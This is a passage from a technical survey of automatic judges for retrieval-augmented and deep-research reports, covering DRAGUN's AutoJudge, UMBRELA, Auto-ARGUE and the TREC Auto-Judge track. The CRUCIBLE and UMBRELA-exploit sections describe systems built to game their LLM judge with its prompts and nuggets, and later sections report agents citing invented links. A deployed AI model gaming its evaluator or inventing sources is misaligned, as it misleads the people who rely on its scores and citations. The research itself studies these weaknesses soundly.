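Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers*, therefore built an automatic judge called AutoJudge. It uses GPT-OSS 120B, which also graded support in the 2025 RAG track. For each article, the prompt contains the article, the rubric and two baseline reports with the assessors' labels, and the model labels a new report in the same way. For the first task, the prompt shows 40 labelled questions from four baseline runs. Assessors had never judged many of these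 questions, and the organisers labelled them "very different", so the judge's examples rely on the assumption that unjudged pairs are very different.

The organisers then scored the participating runs with AutoJudge and compared the results with the assessors'.

| | Questions (first task) | Reports (second task) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs compared | 33 | 26 |
| Identical labels | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.50 |
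| Kendall's tau between rankings | 0.678 | 0.872 |

The 86.7% agreement is only slightly above what a program would have achieved by answering "none" every time, which would have matched the assessors on about 86% of the report labels. Kappa is the better measure here, and its value of 0.50 indicates moderate agreement.

For reports, a tau of 0.872 means that about 6% of the pairs of runs changed order. Five of the 26 runs, all from one team, scored 0.005, apparently because those systems often printed their instructions instead of a report. Any judge would rank them last, which makes the ranking easier to reproduce. But tau would still be between 0.80 and 0.90 without them, so they don't explain the high agreement.

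For questions, AutoJudge and the assessors ranked about 16% of the pairs of runs in opposite orders. Part of this may be because AutoJudge labelled all ten of a system's questions against each rubric question, while the assessors judged only one or two. AutoJudge could credit a good match that no assessor had judged, and this would count as a disagreement.

After the assessors had finished, the organisers also removed questions that asked two things at once, which the rules forbade. A run could therefore lose its judged match and get no credit for that rubric question, even if it included another acceptable question that nobody had judged. GPT-OSS 120B identified the questions to remove, and its published error rates imply that about 14 in every 100 it flagged asked only one thing.

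### Did anyone hold out a team?

The organisers left out only their own baseline runs, four for questions and two for reports, because the examples in the prompts came from those runs. They didn't hold out any participating team to simulate a new system.

This matters less than it would for a pooled collection, because the assessors wrote the rubrics independently of the systems' output, so the rubrics contained no team's contribution to remove. AutoJudge's examples also contained no labels from the 26 runs. In both respects, each run was already equivalent to one from a new system.

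Some of the reports resembled the examples, though. The organisers had published one of their baseline systems as a starter kit, and three teams built on it or reused its search results. Those teams account for 11 of the 26 report runs. AutoJudge may label reports more accurately when they resemble its examples, so it could be less accurate on a later system with a different design. The organisers could check this with existing data by calculating agreement separately for the runs that used neither the kit nor its search results.

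### What DRAGUN did not judge

DRAGUN's label "supports" means that a report contains an expected answer. It does not indicate whether the cited passages support the report's sentences, which neither the assessors nor AutoJudge checked. The one-sentence report on the wildfire article has no citations, yet the guidelines label it "supports" for one answer. A system could replace every citation in its reports with a random passage and keep its score. Zhang and colleagues list citation accuracy as future work.

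This omission matters for at least one participating system, whose developers had ChatGPT write the report from the open web and only afterwards looked for passages in the track's collection to cite. Gienapp and colleagues call this order "generation-then-retrieval". Because the report wasn't based on the cited passages, they may not support what it says, and the track's scores don't measure whether they do.

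The web pages attached to the expected answers show that an answer had a source in 2025, but they can't be used to check citations, because systems had to cite passages by identifier from an older collection. To check citations with the rubrics, someone would first have to find the passages in that collection that confirm each of the 551 answers, which is the third kind of judgment in the table above. Some answers may have no such passage.

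NIST's *2025 DRAGUN Track* (2026) offers the articles, rubrics, judgments and results for download. The tau of 0.872 is good evidence that expected answers can be reused to rank new reports by content when a language model checks the reports against them, but it isn't evidence about whether judgments of support can be reused.

### Matching new text to old judgments

Carrying judgments over to unseen text is older than language models that write answers. Marton and Radul (2006) built *Nuggeteer* to evaluate new answers to TREC's question answering tasks without new assessors. An earlier program, Pourpre, compared the words in an answer with the assessors' descriptions of the nuggets and produced a single similarity score. *Nuggeteer* also used the answers that assessors had already matched to each nugget, and it gave a yes-or-no judgment for each new answer, which made its scores as easy to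 interpret as the official ones.

Pavlu, Rajput and colleagues, in *IR System Evaluation using Nugget-based Test Collections* (2012), did something similar for whole documents and tested it thoroughly. Assessors copied the relevant pieces of information out of a sample of documents, and a program then looked for those pieces in the rest. It breaks each nugget into overlapping groups of *k* words, leaving out common words. For "John Kennedy was elected president in 1960" and *k* = 3, the groups are (John, Kennedy, elected), (Kennedy, elected, president) and (elected, president, 1960). If the shortest stretch of a document containing all the words of a group is *S* words long, the group scores

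$$0.95^{(S-k)/k}$$

A group scores 1 if its words appear side by side, in any order, and less if they are spread out. The nugget's score is the average of its groups' scores, and a document counts as relevant if any nugget scores more than 0.8.

On TREC-8 and on a 2009 web collection, about 88% of the documents that the program called relevant had the same label from TREC's assessors. The program found 65% of the documents that the assessors considered relevant on TREC-8 and 60% on the web collection. When it called a web document relevant that TREC had never judged, paid online workers agreed 73% of the time.

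Pavlu and colleagues also held out the ten systems that had found the largest number of relevant documents of their own, and removed those documents and the nuggets taken from them. On TREC-8, ranking these ten systems by the remaining judgments gave a tau of only 0.33 with the official ranking. Adding the program's inferred judgments raised tau to 0.69 and cut the number of reversed pairs from 15 of 45 to 7. On the web collection, the inferred judgments raised tau only from 0.87 to 0.89.

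The method succeeds at transferring relevance, but it would measure support poorly. A document stating that Kennedy was *not* elected president in 1960 would score well above 0.9 against the nugget, even though it contradicts it. That hardly matters for relevance, because the document is still about the election, but it is crucial for support. Changing 1960 to 1964 lowers the score to 0.67 and prevents a match, but only because the nugget is so short. In a nugget with eight content words, a wrong final word affects only one group out of six, and the resulting score of 0.83 still passes.

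A newer approach compares meanings instead of words. *Adapting Standard Retrieval Benchmarks to Evaluate Generated Answers* (Arabzadeh, Bigdeli and Clarke, 2024) represents each generated answer and a passage already known to be relevant as embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. An answer scores higher the closer its embedding is to the passage's. The answers came from several models and prompts, including "liar" prompts that asked for plausible but wrong answers. Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that old relevance judgments can serve as a reference point for evaluating new answers.

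This method uses passages that assessors judged relevant to the question, not passages that the answer cites, so the score measures the quality of the answer and not its citations. Comparing each sentence with its cited passage would be easy but wouldn't test support, because a sentence can be close in meaning to a passage that doesn't support it. For example, System D's sentence about −25 °C would be very close to d2.

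None of these studies tested whether a judgment about one sentence and its source can be transferred to another sentence. The RAG track's 10,907 judged pairs would allow such a test. A researcher could hide one team's judgments, predict them from the judgments on other teams' sentences that cite the same passages, and compare the predictions with the assessors' grades. Counting how many of the team's sentences have a close match would also be useful, because a transfer method can't predict judgments for the rest.

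### Comparing new systems with old ones

The alternative to transferring judgments is to have a model judge the new text from scratch, as AutoJudge does. But if the older systems keep their human scores, a model that scores more generously than the human judges will inflate only the new system's score.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues observed this effect in conversational search. They removed one system at a time from the pool, had a model judge the documents left without judgments, and measured how far the system moved from its original rank. With GPT-3.5, which tends to give higher grades than people do, the system moved further when more judgments were missing. But when GPT-3.5 judged the whole pool for every system, its ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.86 with the ranking from human judgments for iKAT 23 and 0.90 for CAsT 22. Its kappa with the assessors was only about 0.24, but the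 rankings stayed close because its higher grades affected all systems alike.

A small Llama 3.1 model seemed to do better at filling gaps, returning systems to nearly their original rank no matter how many judgments were missing. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues attribute this to closer agreement with human labels, but their own results contradict that explanation: in the form they used for filling gaps, Llama's kappa with the assessors was between 0.02 and 0.06, barely better than chance. A model can therefore restore a system's rank even if it can hardly tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones, presumably because the missing judgments had little influence on the system's score. This makes restoring a held-out system's rank weak evidence that a judge is accurate.

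The DRAGUN organisers published AutoJudge's labels for the old runs along with the assessors' labels, so a researcher can compare a new system's AutoJudge score with those of the old runs. Placing the new score directly in the official table of human scores would repeat the mistake made with GPT-3.5.

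## CRUCIBLE and Auto-Judge: testing the automatic judges

A generous judge does little harm to a ranking as long as it judges every system, old and new. If language models can judge every system well enough, an evaluation campaign could manage without human assessors. For a typical TREC track, NIST needs about six people for two to four weeks just to judge relevance.

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether models should replace human judges. Most of the debate is about relevance, because evaluation campaigns have more data on it, but many of the arguments also apply to judging whether sources support an answer. Two newer projects test automatic judges directly. CRUCIBLE is an answer-writing system built around the judge that will score it, and Auto-Judge compares many judges on the same answers.

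### The case for replacing assessors

In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rejudge the runs of a 2021 TREC track. The ranking of systems based on its judgments had a tau of 0.86 with the official ranking. The researchers still advised against replacing human judges, because a search engine has to be useful to people and a model might have undiscovered biases.

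*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) came to the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. The study used 77 runs from the retrieval task of the 2024 RAG track and UMBRELA, an open-source imitation of the tool Microsoft uses to judge Bing's search results. UMBRELA uses GPT-4o to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. The study compared assessors working alone, UMBRELA working alone, assessors grading passages that UMBRELA had chosen, and assessors correcting UMBRELA's grades.

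UMBRELA's ranking had a tau of 0.89 with the assessors' ranking, and splitting the work between UMBRELA and the assessors didn't bring the rankings closer. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace assessors when the aim is to compare runs. They don't claim that its individual grades match the assessors' grades, which were stricter. This applies Voorhees's argument about assessors to a model. In Parry and colleagues' study, the rankings from two groups of people had a tau of 0.88 to 0.90, so by this standard UMBRELA is about as good as a second group of people. Thakur and colleagues made a similar argument for letting GPT-4o judge support.

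The result doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 performed very similarly, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model slightly worse, and smaller ones worse still. But the result does vary with the measure. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that in earlier studies of Portuguese collections, models and people ranked systems similarly on some measures, but not on precision and recall in the top ten results.

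### Can a judge recognise a system better than itself?

Ian Soboroff of NIST co-authored the UMBRELA study, but in the same year he argued against using models this way. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) starts from the idea that judging and searching are the same task, since both involve predicting which documents are relevant. On this view, if you trusted a model's judgments, you would use the model as your search engine.

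Soboroff therefore argues that the judge sets a ceiling. Its judgments serve as the answer key, so a system that reproduces them exactly gets a perfect score. A new model that improves on the judge has to differ from the key somewhere, and each difference lowers its score, so it will look worse than a model that merely copies the judge. Human judgments impose a ceiling too, but Soboroff finds that acceptable because search engines are supposed to reach human performance.

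The ceiling on scores is real, but it doesn't always put systems in the wrong order. Suppose each item is either relevant or not, the judge is right about a share $j$ of the items, a system is right about a share $s$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of items on which they agree is

$$a = js + (1-j)(1-s)$$

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of yes/no items and its errors are independent of the systems' errors. It will agree with an equally accurate system on 68% of the items, and with a system that is right 95% of the time on 77%. The better system therefore scores higher, even though it is more accurate than the judge. But a system built on the same model as the judge may make exactly the same mistakes. It would then agree with the judge on every item and rank first, despite being right on only about 80%. Whether the judge and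 the systems share errors therefore matters more than whether the judge is more accurate than the systems.

Soboroff makes an exception for a judge that has information the systems lack, such as a model trained on assessors' judgments for the same topics. Auto-ARGUE, the automatic judge from the RAGTIME track, has this kind of advantage when it checks for nuggets, because people wrote them and the systems didn't have them. It has no such advantage when it checks for support, because the system also had the sentence and document being compared.

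### Building the judge into the system

Clarke and Dietz (2024) replied to Upadhyay and colleagues in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, using data from the same track. One of their arguments is that the tau of 0.89 is partly due to very weak runs, which any judge can recognise. Among the 20 best runs by the assessors' judgments, tau was 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs of runs were in the opposite order. Researchers who want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones need the top of the ranking to be right.

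Clarke's team had also entered a run designed to exploit UMBRELA. The team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had a model compare the highest-graded passages in pairs. The run ranked fifth on UMBRELA's grades and 28th on the assessors'. The team's prompt differed from UMBRELA's, so keeping the official prompt secret wouldn't have prevented the inflated ranking.

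In a second run from the team, a model reordered the organisers' baseline run by relevance. This raised it from ninth to fourth place in the assessors' ranking and from seventh to third in UMBRELA's. Using a judge inside a search system can be a real improvement, so honest developers will do it.

To simulate every system using UMBRELA to rank its passages, Clarke and Dietz reordered the passages in each run by UMBRELA's grades and scored the runs again. The table shows the rank correlation (tau) between UMBRELA's ranking of the systems and the assessors' ranking.

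| Systems compared | Original runs | Runs reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The negative value is based on only five systems, which form ten pairs, and seven of those pairs were reversed. For the top 15 and top 20, agreement was already weak before the reordering, which lowered tau by 0.07. Some of that weakness would probably appear with any judge. Tau tends to be lower among systems with similar scores, and assessors had judged only 27 queries, so a second group of people might also have ranked the best systems differently. Clarke and Dietz don't compare rankings from two groups of people.

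Twelve of the reordered systems had NDCG scores above 0.95 according to UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 according to the assessors. NDCG reaches 1 when the most relevant passages come first. The assessors also found that the reordering improved the systems, but by much less than UMBRELA's scores suggest.

### What the two sides agree on

Clarke and Dietz later wrote *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) with Nick Craswell, a co-author of the UMBRELA study, and other researchers from universities and industry. They accept that model judges are fast and cheap, but list 13 ways they can mislead. The main one is circularity, when the judge's signal gets into the systems it judges. They compare it to declaring the top ten results of the keyword search method BM25 relevant and then finding that BM25 has perfect precision in the top ten. Nobody would accept that experiment,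 but scoring a system with the model that ordered its results has the same structure.

They also warn about self-preference, the tendency of a model to give higher scores to text that resembles its own. GPT-4, for instance, may favour answers from systems built on GPT-4 even when people see no difference in quality. One precaution is to judge with a model family that none of the systems use, though models trained on much the same text may still have similar preferences. Another is to have several models vote, excluding any model related to the system being judged.

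These precautions are hard to enforce in an open campaign, where teams can use any model they like. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a different compromise, which calibrates a model's scores on a few human grades so that assessors need to judge only the items on which the model has low confidence. This saves work, but it can't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence.

### CRUCIBLE: a system that knows its judge

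The reordering experiment was about lists of passages. Laura Dietz, Bryan Li and colleagues carried out a similar one for written answers with citations in *Insider Knowledge*. They built a system called CRUCIBLE and gave it various pieces of information about Auto-ARGUE. Its basic version writes a report in four steps:

1. A language model writes its own nuggets for the request, in the same question-and-answer form that Auto-ARGUE uses.
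2. A search system retrieves the top 20 documents.
3. The model extracts passages that answer the nugget questions and turns them into self-contained sentences.
4. The program picks the sentences with the highest confidence for each nugget, up to the length limit, and cites the document each one came from.

The team tested CRUCIBLE on 19 report requests from a 2024 TREC pilot task, with ten million documents in Chinese, Russian and Persian and their machine translations into English. The choice of task mattered because TREC's assessors had written the 10 to 20 nuggets for each request without help from a language model. A system's ability to guess the nuggets would have been less surprising if a model had helped write them. CRUCIBLE and Auto-ARGUE both used the same Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters.

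CRUCIBLE then received two kinds of secret information. The first was the prompts that Auto-ARGUE uses to decide whether a document supports a sentence and whether a sentence contains a nugget. CRUCIBLE used these prompts to check its own candidate sentences and threw out the ones that failed. The second was the assessors' nuggets, which replaced the nuggets from the first step.

| What CRUCIBLE knew | Effect on Auto-ARGUE's scores |
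|---|---|
| The prompt for citation support | citation support 18–20% higher |
| That prompt and a nugget check on the extracted passage | citation support 24–33% higher |
| The assessors' nuggets | nugget recall 44–59% higher |
| The assessors' nuggets and the prompts | 0.97–0.99 on all four measures |

The percentages are relative to the basic version, and the ranges cover short, medium and long reports. The four measures in the last row are nugget recall, nuggets per sentence, the share of sentences containing a nugget, and citation support. *Insider Knowledge* treats the near-perfect scores as artefacts.

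The prompts alone didn't generally raise nugget recall. A filter can only remove sentences, and some of those it removes contain nuggets, so recall usually went down. CRUCIBLE needed information about what the assessors were looking for to get high scores for content.

The team also compared CRUCIBLE with systems designed without Auto-ARGUE in mind, and found that CRUCIBLE had an advantage of 16% to 100%. This is weaker evidence about inside knowledge, because the systems differ in many other ways and CRUCIBLE may simply be better.

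### Real improvement and inflated scores

Filtering citations with the judge's prompt has two effects, which an invented example illustrates. Suppose a system has 100 candidate sentences, and the cited documents support 70 of them. The judge correctly accepts 63 of those 70 and wrongly accepts 9 of the other 30.

| | Sentences in the report | Support according to the judge | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|
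| Without the filter | 100 | 72% | 70% |
| With the filter | 72 | 100% | 87.5% |

The filter improves the report because it removes 21 unsupported sentences and only 7 supported ones. But the judge's score rises by 28 points, while actual support rises by only 17.5. The score of 100% is also no longer evidence of how well the report is supported. A judge that accepted sentences at random, and always repeated its decisions when asked again, would also give the filtered report 100%, but actual support would stay at about 70%.

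The results from TREC 2025 fit this pattern. In RAGTIME, the citation filter raised CRUCIBLE's automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where human assessors graded support, the team's methods varied more, with precision scores of 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80. *Insider Knowledge* takes this as a sign that the attack on the judge worked. The contrast is suggestive, but the two tracks had different topics and rules for support, so it can't show how much of the automatic gain was real.

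The team's two RAGTIME runs, one with the filter and one without, make a better comparison. The filter added 12 points according to Auto-ARGUE and 5 according to the assessors, or about 8 after the same rough correction for missing judgments as before. So probably between two fifths and two thirds of the automatic gain was real, at least for this pair.

There is hardly any human evidence about the nuggets. The team members read two reports on a single topic, one from the basic version and one from the version with both secrets, and couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts. One member found the citations in the second report more trustworthy.

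### Should organisers publish the nuggets and prompts?

Keeping the nuggets secret, the obvious response to CRUCIBLE, conflicts with the purpose of a test collection, which is to let anyone score a new system at any time. Older collections had the same weakness in principle. As Soboroff notes, you can turn the published relevance judgments into a run and get a perfect score. But everyone would recognise that as cheating, and researchers mostly don't do it.

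A system can guess some of the assessors' nuggets without cheating. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, CRUCIBLE's basic version and an assessor both wrote a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a man named Dewayne Johnson. Guessing will be easier if a language model drafts the nuggets and people only filter them, as in some current evaluations. Such guessing should inflate scores less than the extreme case of giving CRUCIBLE every nugget, but nobody has measured its effect in a real campaign.

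*Insider Knowledge* recommends platforms on which researchers can test systems without seeing the evaluation data, such as TIRA, where teams submit software for the organisers to run. This would protect nuggets fairly well but support judgements much less, because hiding the judge's prompt conceals little. Any careful developer will use a model to check whether each document supports the sentence that cites it, and the team itself recommends that future systems do so. The judge would therefore have to use a different model and method from the developer's check, or people would have to judge at least a sample of the citations.

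### Auto-Judge: comparing the judges

Each TREC track has so far chosen its own automatic judge, with little evidence that it was the best one available. Auto-Judge, a project by Dietz and researchers at several other universities, collects such evidence. (It is separate from DRAGUN's AutoJudge, the single judge described in the previous section.) *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. After the teams in a TREC track submit their answers, the organisers remove the team names and send the answers to researchers who have built judges. Each judge scores the answers and ranks the systems. Once the assessors' judgments are available, the organisers compare each judge's results with them.

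The order matters because a language model may have seen older test collections in training and remember the right labels. Here the judges produce their scores before a model provider could have trained on the human scores. The organisers are also withholding the reference scores for their pilot data, and researchers get their results from an online service. This addresses memorised labels but doesn't prevent circularity, since a judge and the system it scores can still use the same model.

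The pilot data come from three TREC 2025 tracks.

| Task | Runs | Topics | Topics with human judgments | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGUN, background reports | 28 | 30 | 30 | 840 |
| RAG track, passages supplied | 25 | 105 | 22 | 2,625 |
| RAG track, own search | 51 | 105 | 22 | 5,332 |
| RAGTIME, reports | 59 | 122 | 16 | 7,198 |

RAGTIME's 122 topics are presumably its 61 requests, each counted at both lengths. The assessors eventually finished 34 requests, so the pilot must have taken place before they were done.

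Farzi and colleagues measure agreement on rankings, on individual labels, and on which of two answers is better. They have published baseline results only for rankings. The simplest baseline combines keyword matches, length and overlap with the query, without using a language model. For the RAG track and RAGTIME, another baseline applies UMBRELA's prompt to the whole answer instead of a passage. For DRAGUN, a baseline uses a short prompt about how well the report helps a reader assess the article. The table shows the baselines' tau correlation with the official rankings.

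| Judge | DRAGUN, expected answers | RAG track, essential nuggets | RAGTIME, nugget coverage | RAGTIME, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0.531 | 0.264 | 0.382 | 0.251 |
| Prompt with Llama 3.1 | 0.395 | 0.486 | 0.691 | 0.539 |
| Prompt with Qwen 2.5 | 0.432 | 0.507 | 0.673 | 0.473 |
| Qwen 2.5 for relevance, Llama 3.1 for support | – | – | – | 0.579 |

On DRAGUN, counting words and matching keywords gave a better ranking than either language model, although both models did better on a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. DRAGUN's own judge, which had the assessors' rubrics and some labelled examples, reached 0.872. It also used a newer model, so the rubrics may not explain the whole difference, but the baseline results suggest that a one-line description may not be enough for a model to apply the assessors' criteria.

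None of these baselines compares a model's judgments of support with the assessors'. The RAG track and DRAGUN columns are about content. Only RAGTIME compares judgments of support, and it uses another model as the reference.

### The same prompt on an older model

For RAGTIME, Farzi and colleagues ran Auto-ARGUE's citation-checking prompt on Llama 3.1. Auto-ARGUE's official scores came from Llama 3.3, a later version of the same size. The two rankings of systems agreed much less than one would expect from such similar models, with a tau of 0.465 for the share of supported sentences and 0.453 for the share of supported citations. A tau of 0.465 means that about 27% of the pairs of systems are in opposite order in the two rankings.

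This result concerns reproducibility, meaning whether two researchers who use "the same" judge would rank the same systems in the same way. It does not measure the judge's accuracy. Farzi and colleagues describe their reference rankings in general as human, but they also state that Auto-ARGUE produced RAGTIME's official scores. Tran and colleagues, who developed their own judges on the pilot data, write that its RAGTIME reference contains very few human judgments. If the older model disagrees with the newer one, either could be closer to what an assessor would decide.

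Farzi and colleagues attribute the gap to the different Llama versions and a different way of adding up the judgments, without separating the two effects. Their judge divides the number of supported sentences by the number of sentences with citations, while RAGTIME's official definition divides by the number of all sentences in the report. That choice can matter a great deal, as it did for the GPT-4o system in the 2024 RAG track that ranked fifth by precision and 23rd by recall. But it probably isn't the main cause of the low tau here, because agreement was no better on the share of supported citations, which doesn't count uncited sentences.

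A likelier reason is that many systems had very similar scores. In RAGTIME, Auto-ARGUE gave several runs support scores above 0.93, so a few changed decisions could move a run by many places. The ordinary correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.80, much higher than tau. The judges apparently agreed on which systems were good and bad, but not on the order of systems with similar scores. The version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking was only 0.347.

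Other comparisons make the 0.465 look even stranger.

| Rankings compared on RAGTIME, by support | Tau |
|---|---|
| Auto-ARGUE's prompt on Llama 3.1, and Auto-ARGUE | 0.465 |
| Small entailment model of Tran and colleagues, and the pilot reference (mostly Auto-ARGUE) | 0.527 |
| Auto-ARGUE, and the assessors | 0.663 |

A small classifier with no prompt matched the reference slightly better than Auto-ARGUE's prompt did, and Auto-ARGUE agreed with people more than with a nearly identical judge. The three comparisons may not cover the same runs and topics, so these differences are only approximate. Still, researchers evidently need to report the exact model and counting rule with any Auto-ARGUE support score. If a researcher scores a new system with one version of Llama and compares the result with published scores from another version, the difference may come from the judge.

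### Judging the judges by human scores

The 2026 contest of the workshop RAG4Reports used RAGTIME reports that people had judged, so it tested accuracy as well as reproducibility. According to Tran and colleagues, Auto-ARGUE's combined score had a tau of 0.636 with the human ranking. The organisers had entered it for comparison, and it did better than every submitted judge, including the winning entailment model. Ranking reports by length alone gave 0.222, and random scores gave −0.143, which shows how far tau can be from zero by chance.

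In the pilot data, the best judge to enter depended on the measure used. The entailment model ranked first by agreement with the pilot's citation scores but last by agreement with nugget coverage, excluding the length and random baselines. One judge that used a checklist of five content requirements showed the opposite pattern, with a tau of 0.669 for nugget coverage and −0.048 for citation support, and it reached only about 0.30 in the contest. A judge can therefore be good at recognising reports with the right content without being able to recognise those with sound citations.

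### The 2026 track

Auto-Judge became a regular TREC track in 2026. According to its website, the task is to score the runs of two other 2026 tracks. These are probably RAG and RAGTIME, since NIST lists no other 2026 tracks in which systems write cited reports. The organisers released the runs on 26 August and moved the deadline for judges from 30 September to 14 October. They planned to compare the judges with the assessors only after the conference in November, and no results seem to be public yet.

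*TREC Auto-Judge*, the track's proposal by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, sets out plans for later years. In the second year, the organisers want to add adversarial tests to the runs to see which judges they fool. In the third, automatic judges would work alongside human assessors, if funding allows. In the fourth, the automatic judges would predict when old human judgments are safe to reuse without calling in assessors again.

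The proposal would also name a "BEST Auto-Judge" each year and encourage researchers to use it to develop systems when they can't get human judgments. That would be better than every team picking its own judge, but it would also give every developer the same target. If many of them filter their sentences with the winning judge, the next year's runs will resemble CRUCIBLE's, and the judge's agreement with assessors on earlier runs won't show how well it ranks the new ones.

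## Deep research reports: long answers, expert readers and a changing web

The judges in the Auto-Judge pilot all scored answers written from a fixed collection. Deep research agents, such as those from OpenAI and Google, search the live web for minutes at a time, read many pages and write a long report with inline citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted an average of 113 links per question for Google's agent and 41 for OpenAI's, compared with 3 to 24 for models that did a single search.

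Evaluators of deep research reports face the same problem as the 2023 audit, because each agent reads different pages and nobody has a frozen copy of them. The reports' length also makes them harder to evaluate, since a sentence on page four may make sense only to someone who has read page three.

### Pages that vanished and pages that never existed

Rao and colleagues tested about 23,000 links from ten systems' stored answers to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions. When a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a page with an archived copy "stale" and one without "hallucinated".

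| System | Links | Failed | Stale | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, single search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than single-search models, at 10.7% against 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied 73% of the links behind the first figure, and OpenAI's agent invented links less often than six of the eight single-search models. They also call their rates of invented links a lower bound, which is doubtful because real pages that the archive never visited count as invented and push the rates up.

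Whether a dead link should count as a failed citation depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A reader can't check the sentence today, but the agent may have read a page that fully supported it before the page disappeared. Other pages still exist but block automated programs. In a second set of 168,021 links, between 7% and 17% of each model's links returned an error that websites often send to such programs, and most of these links led to academic publishers. A person could open most of those pages, but an automatic judge often can't. If the evaluator drops them, the sample loses many of its journal articles.

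### Checking citations on the live web

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. A program splits each report into sentences, fetches the cited pages and checks whether each link opens. A language model then decides whether each page is on the same topic as the sentence that cites it and whether it supports the facts in that sentence.

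| Model | Link opens | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Relevance and support again diverge widely. For GPT-5.4, nearly all the cited pages were on topic, but fewer than half supported the sentence.

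The support figures depend heavily on how the program assigns citations to sentences, though. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it as well. Here is an invented example: "A trial followed 300 heat pumps in Finland over two winters. In the second winter, only half as many switched to electric heating. The manufacturer credits a software update [7]." The program would check all three sentences against source 7, a press release that mentions the update and the improvement but not the size of the trial.

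The TREC RAG track's rules treat the first two sentences as uncited, so one sentence in three has support. Onweller's program tests all three sentences against page 7, and two should pass. But its judge is given one sentence at a time, and the second sentence alone doesn't show what "the second" was or what switched to electric heating. A strict judge would therefore reject it, and the score would again be one in three. If the writer meant the citation to cover only the last sentence, the report's single citation is correct.

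Onweller and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls (searches or page visits) the agents could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, which may be right, but an agent that reads more pages will probably also write more sentences that combine several of them. The judge checks the whole sentence against one page at a time, much as RAGTIME's assessors did, so a sentence that needs two pages fails against both. Testing each sentence against all its pages together would show how much of the decline comes from facts the sources don't support.

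Not every developer reports citation scores. DeepResearch Bench has a citation check called FACT, but the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) omits it and gives only scores for report quality. The paper notes that the number of effective citations depends on a report's length.

### Asking experts

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined how well a benchmark for scientific reports agrees with experts in the field. The benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2, has 100 test questions about computer science from real users and another 100 for development. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the claims in each section of a report with their citations, then checks which claims and citations are supported by excerpts that the system being tested took from its sources. If the system gives only a paper's title, Gemini can still award half credit. Citation precision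 and citation recall make up half of the total score. The other half measures whether the report covers the expected points and stays on the question.

Five experts, four of them with doctorates, ranked reports from six systems, three at a time. A comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. For any two reports, an expert could prefer either one or call it a tie, and two experts made the same choice only 55% of the time. The benchmark's total score agreed with an expert almost as often, at 51.6%, while its citation scores alone agreed about 42% of the time. The lower figure is at most weak evidence against the citation scores, because an expert can prefer a report for many reasons unrelated to its citations.

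Hwang and colleagues therefore had experts judge the citations directly. For questions close to their own field, the experts agreed with the benchmark in 63% of cases about which of two reports had better citation recall. For questions they wrote themselves, they agreed with it in 53%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people with deeper knowledge have more specific expectations about how well a claim should be supported. But the percentages come from only 60 and 75 pairs of reports, so the difference could be due to chance. One of the systems had also changed between the two comparisons.

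The design was also flawed, because each expert picked five to eight claims that seemed central while the judge used its own list. As a result, they were often judging different claims. In a follow-up study, 15 researchers in language technology and AI assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. Each researcher saw the question, a claim and the excerpts from its sources, and was told to accept the claim only if the sources supported every part of it.

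| | All systems | Without Elicit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on whether a claim has full support | 69% | 75% |
| Agreement on whether a citation supports its claim | 75% | 81% |

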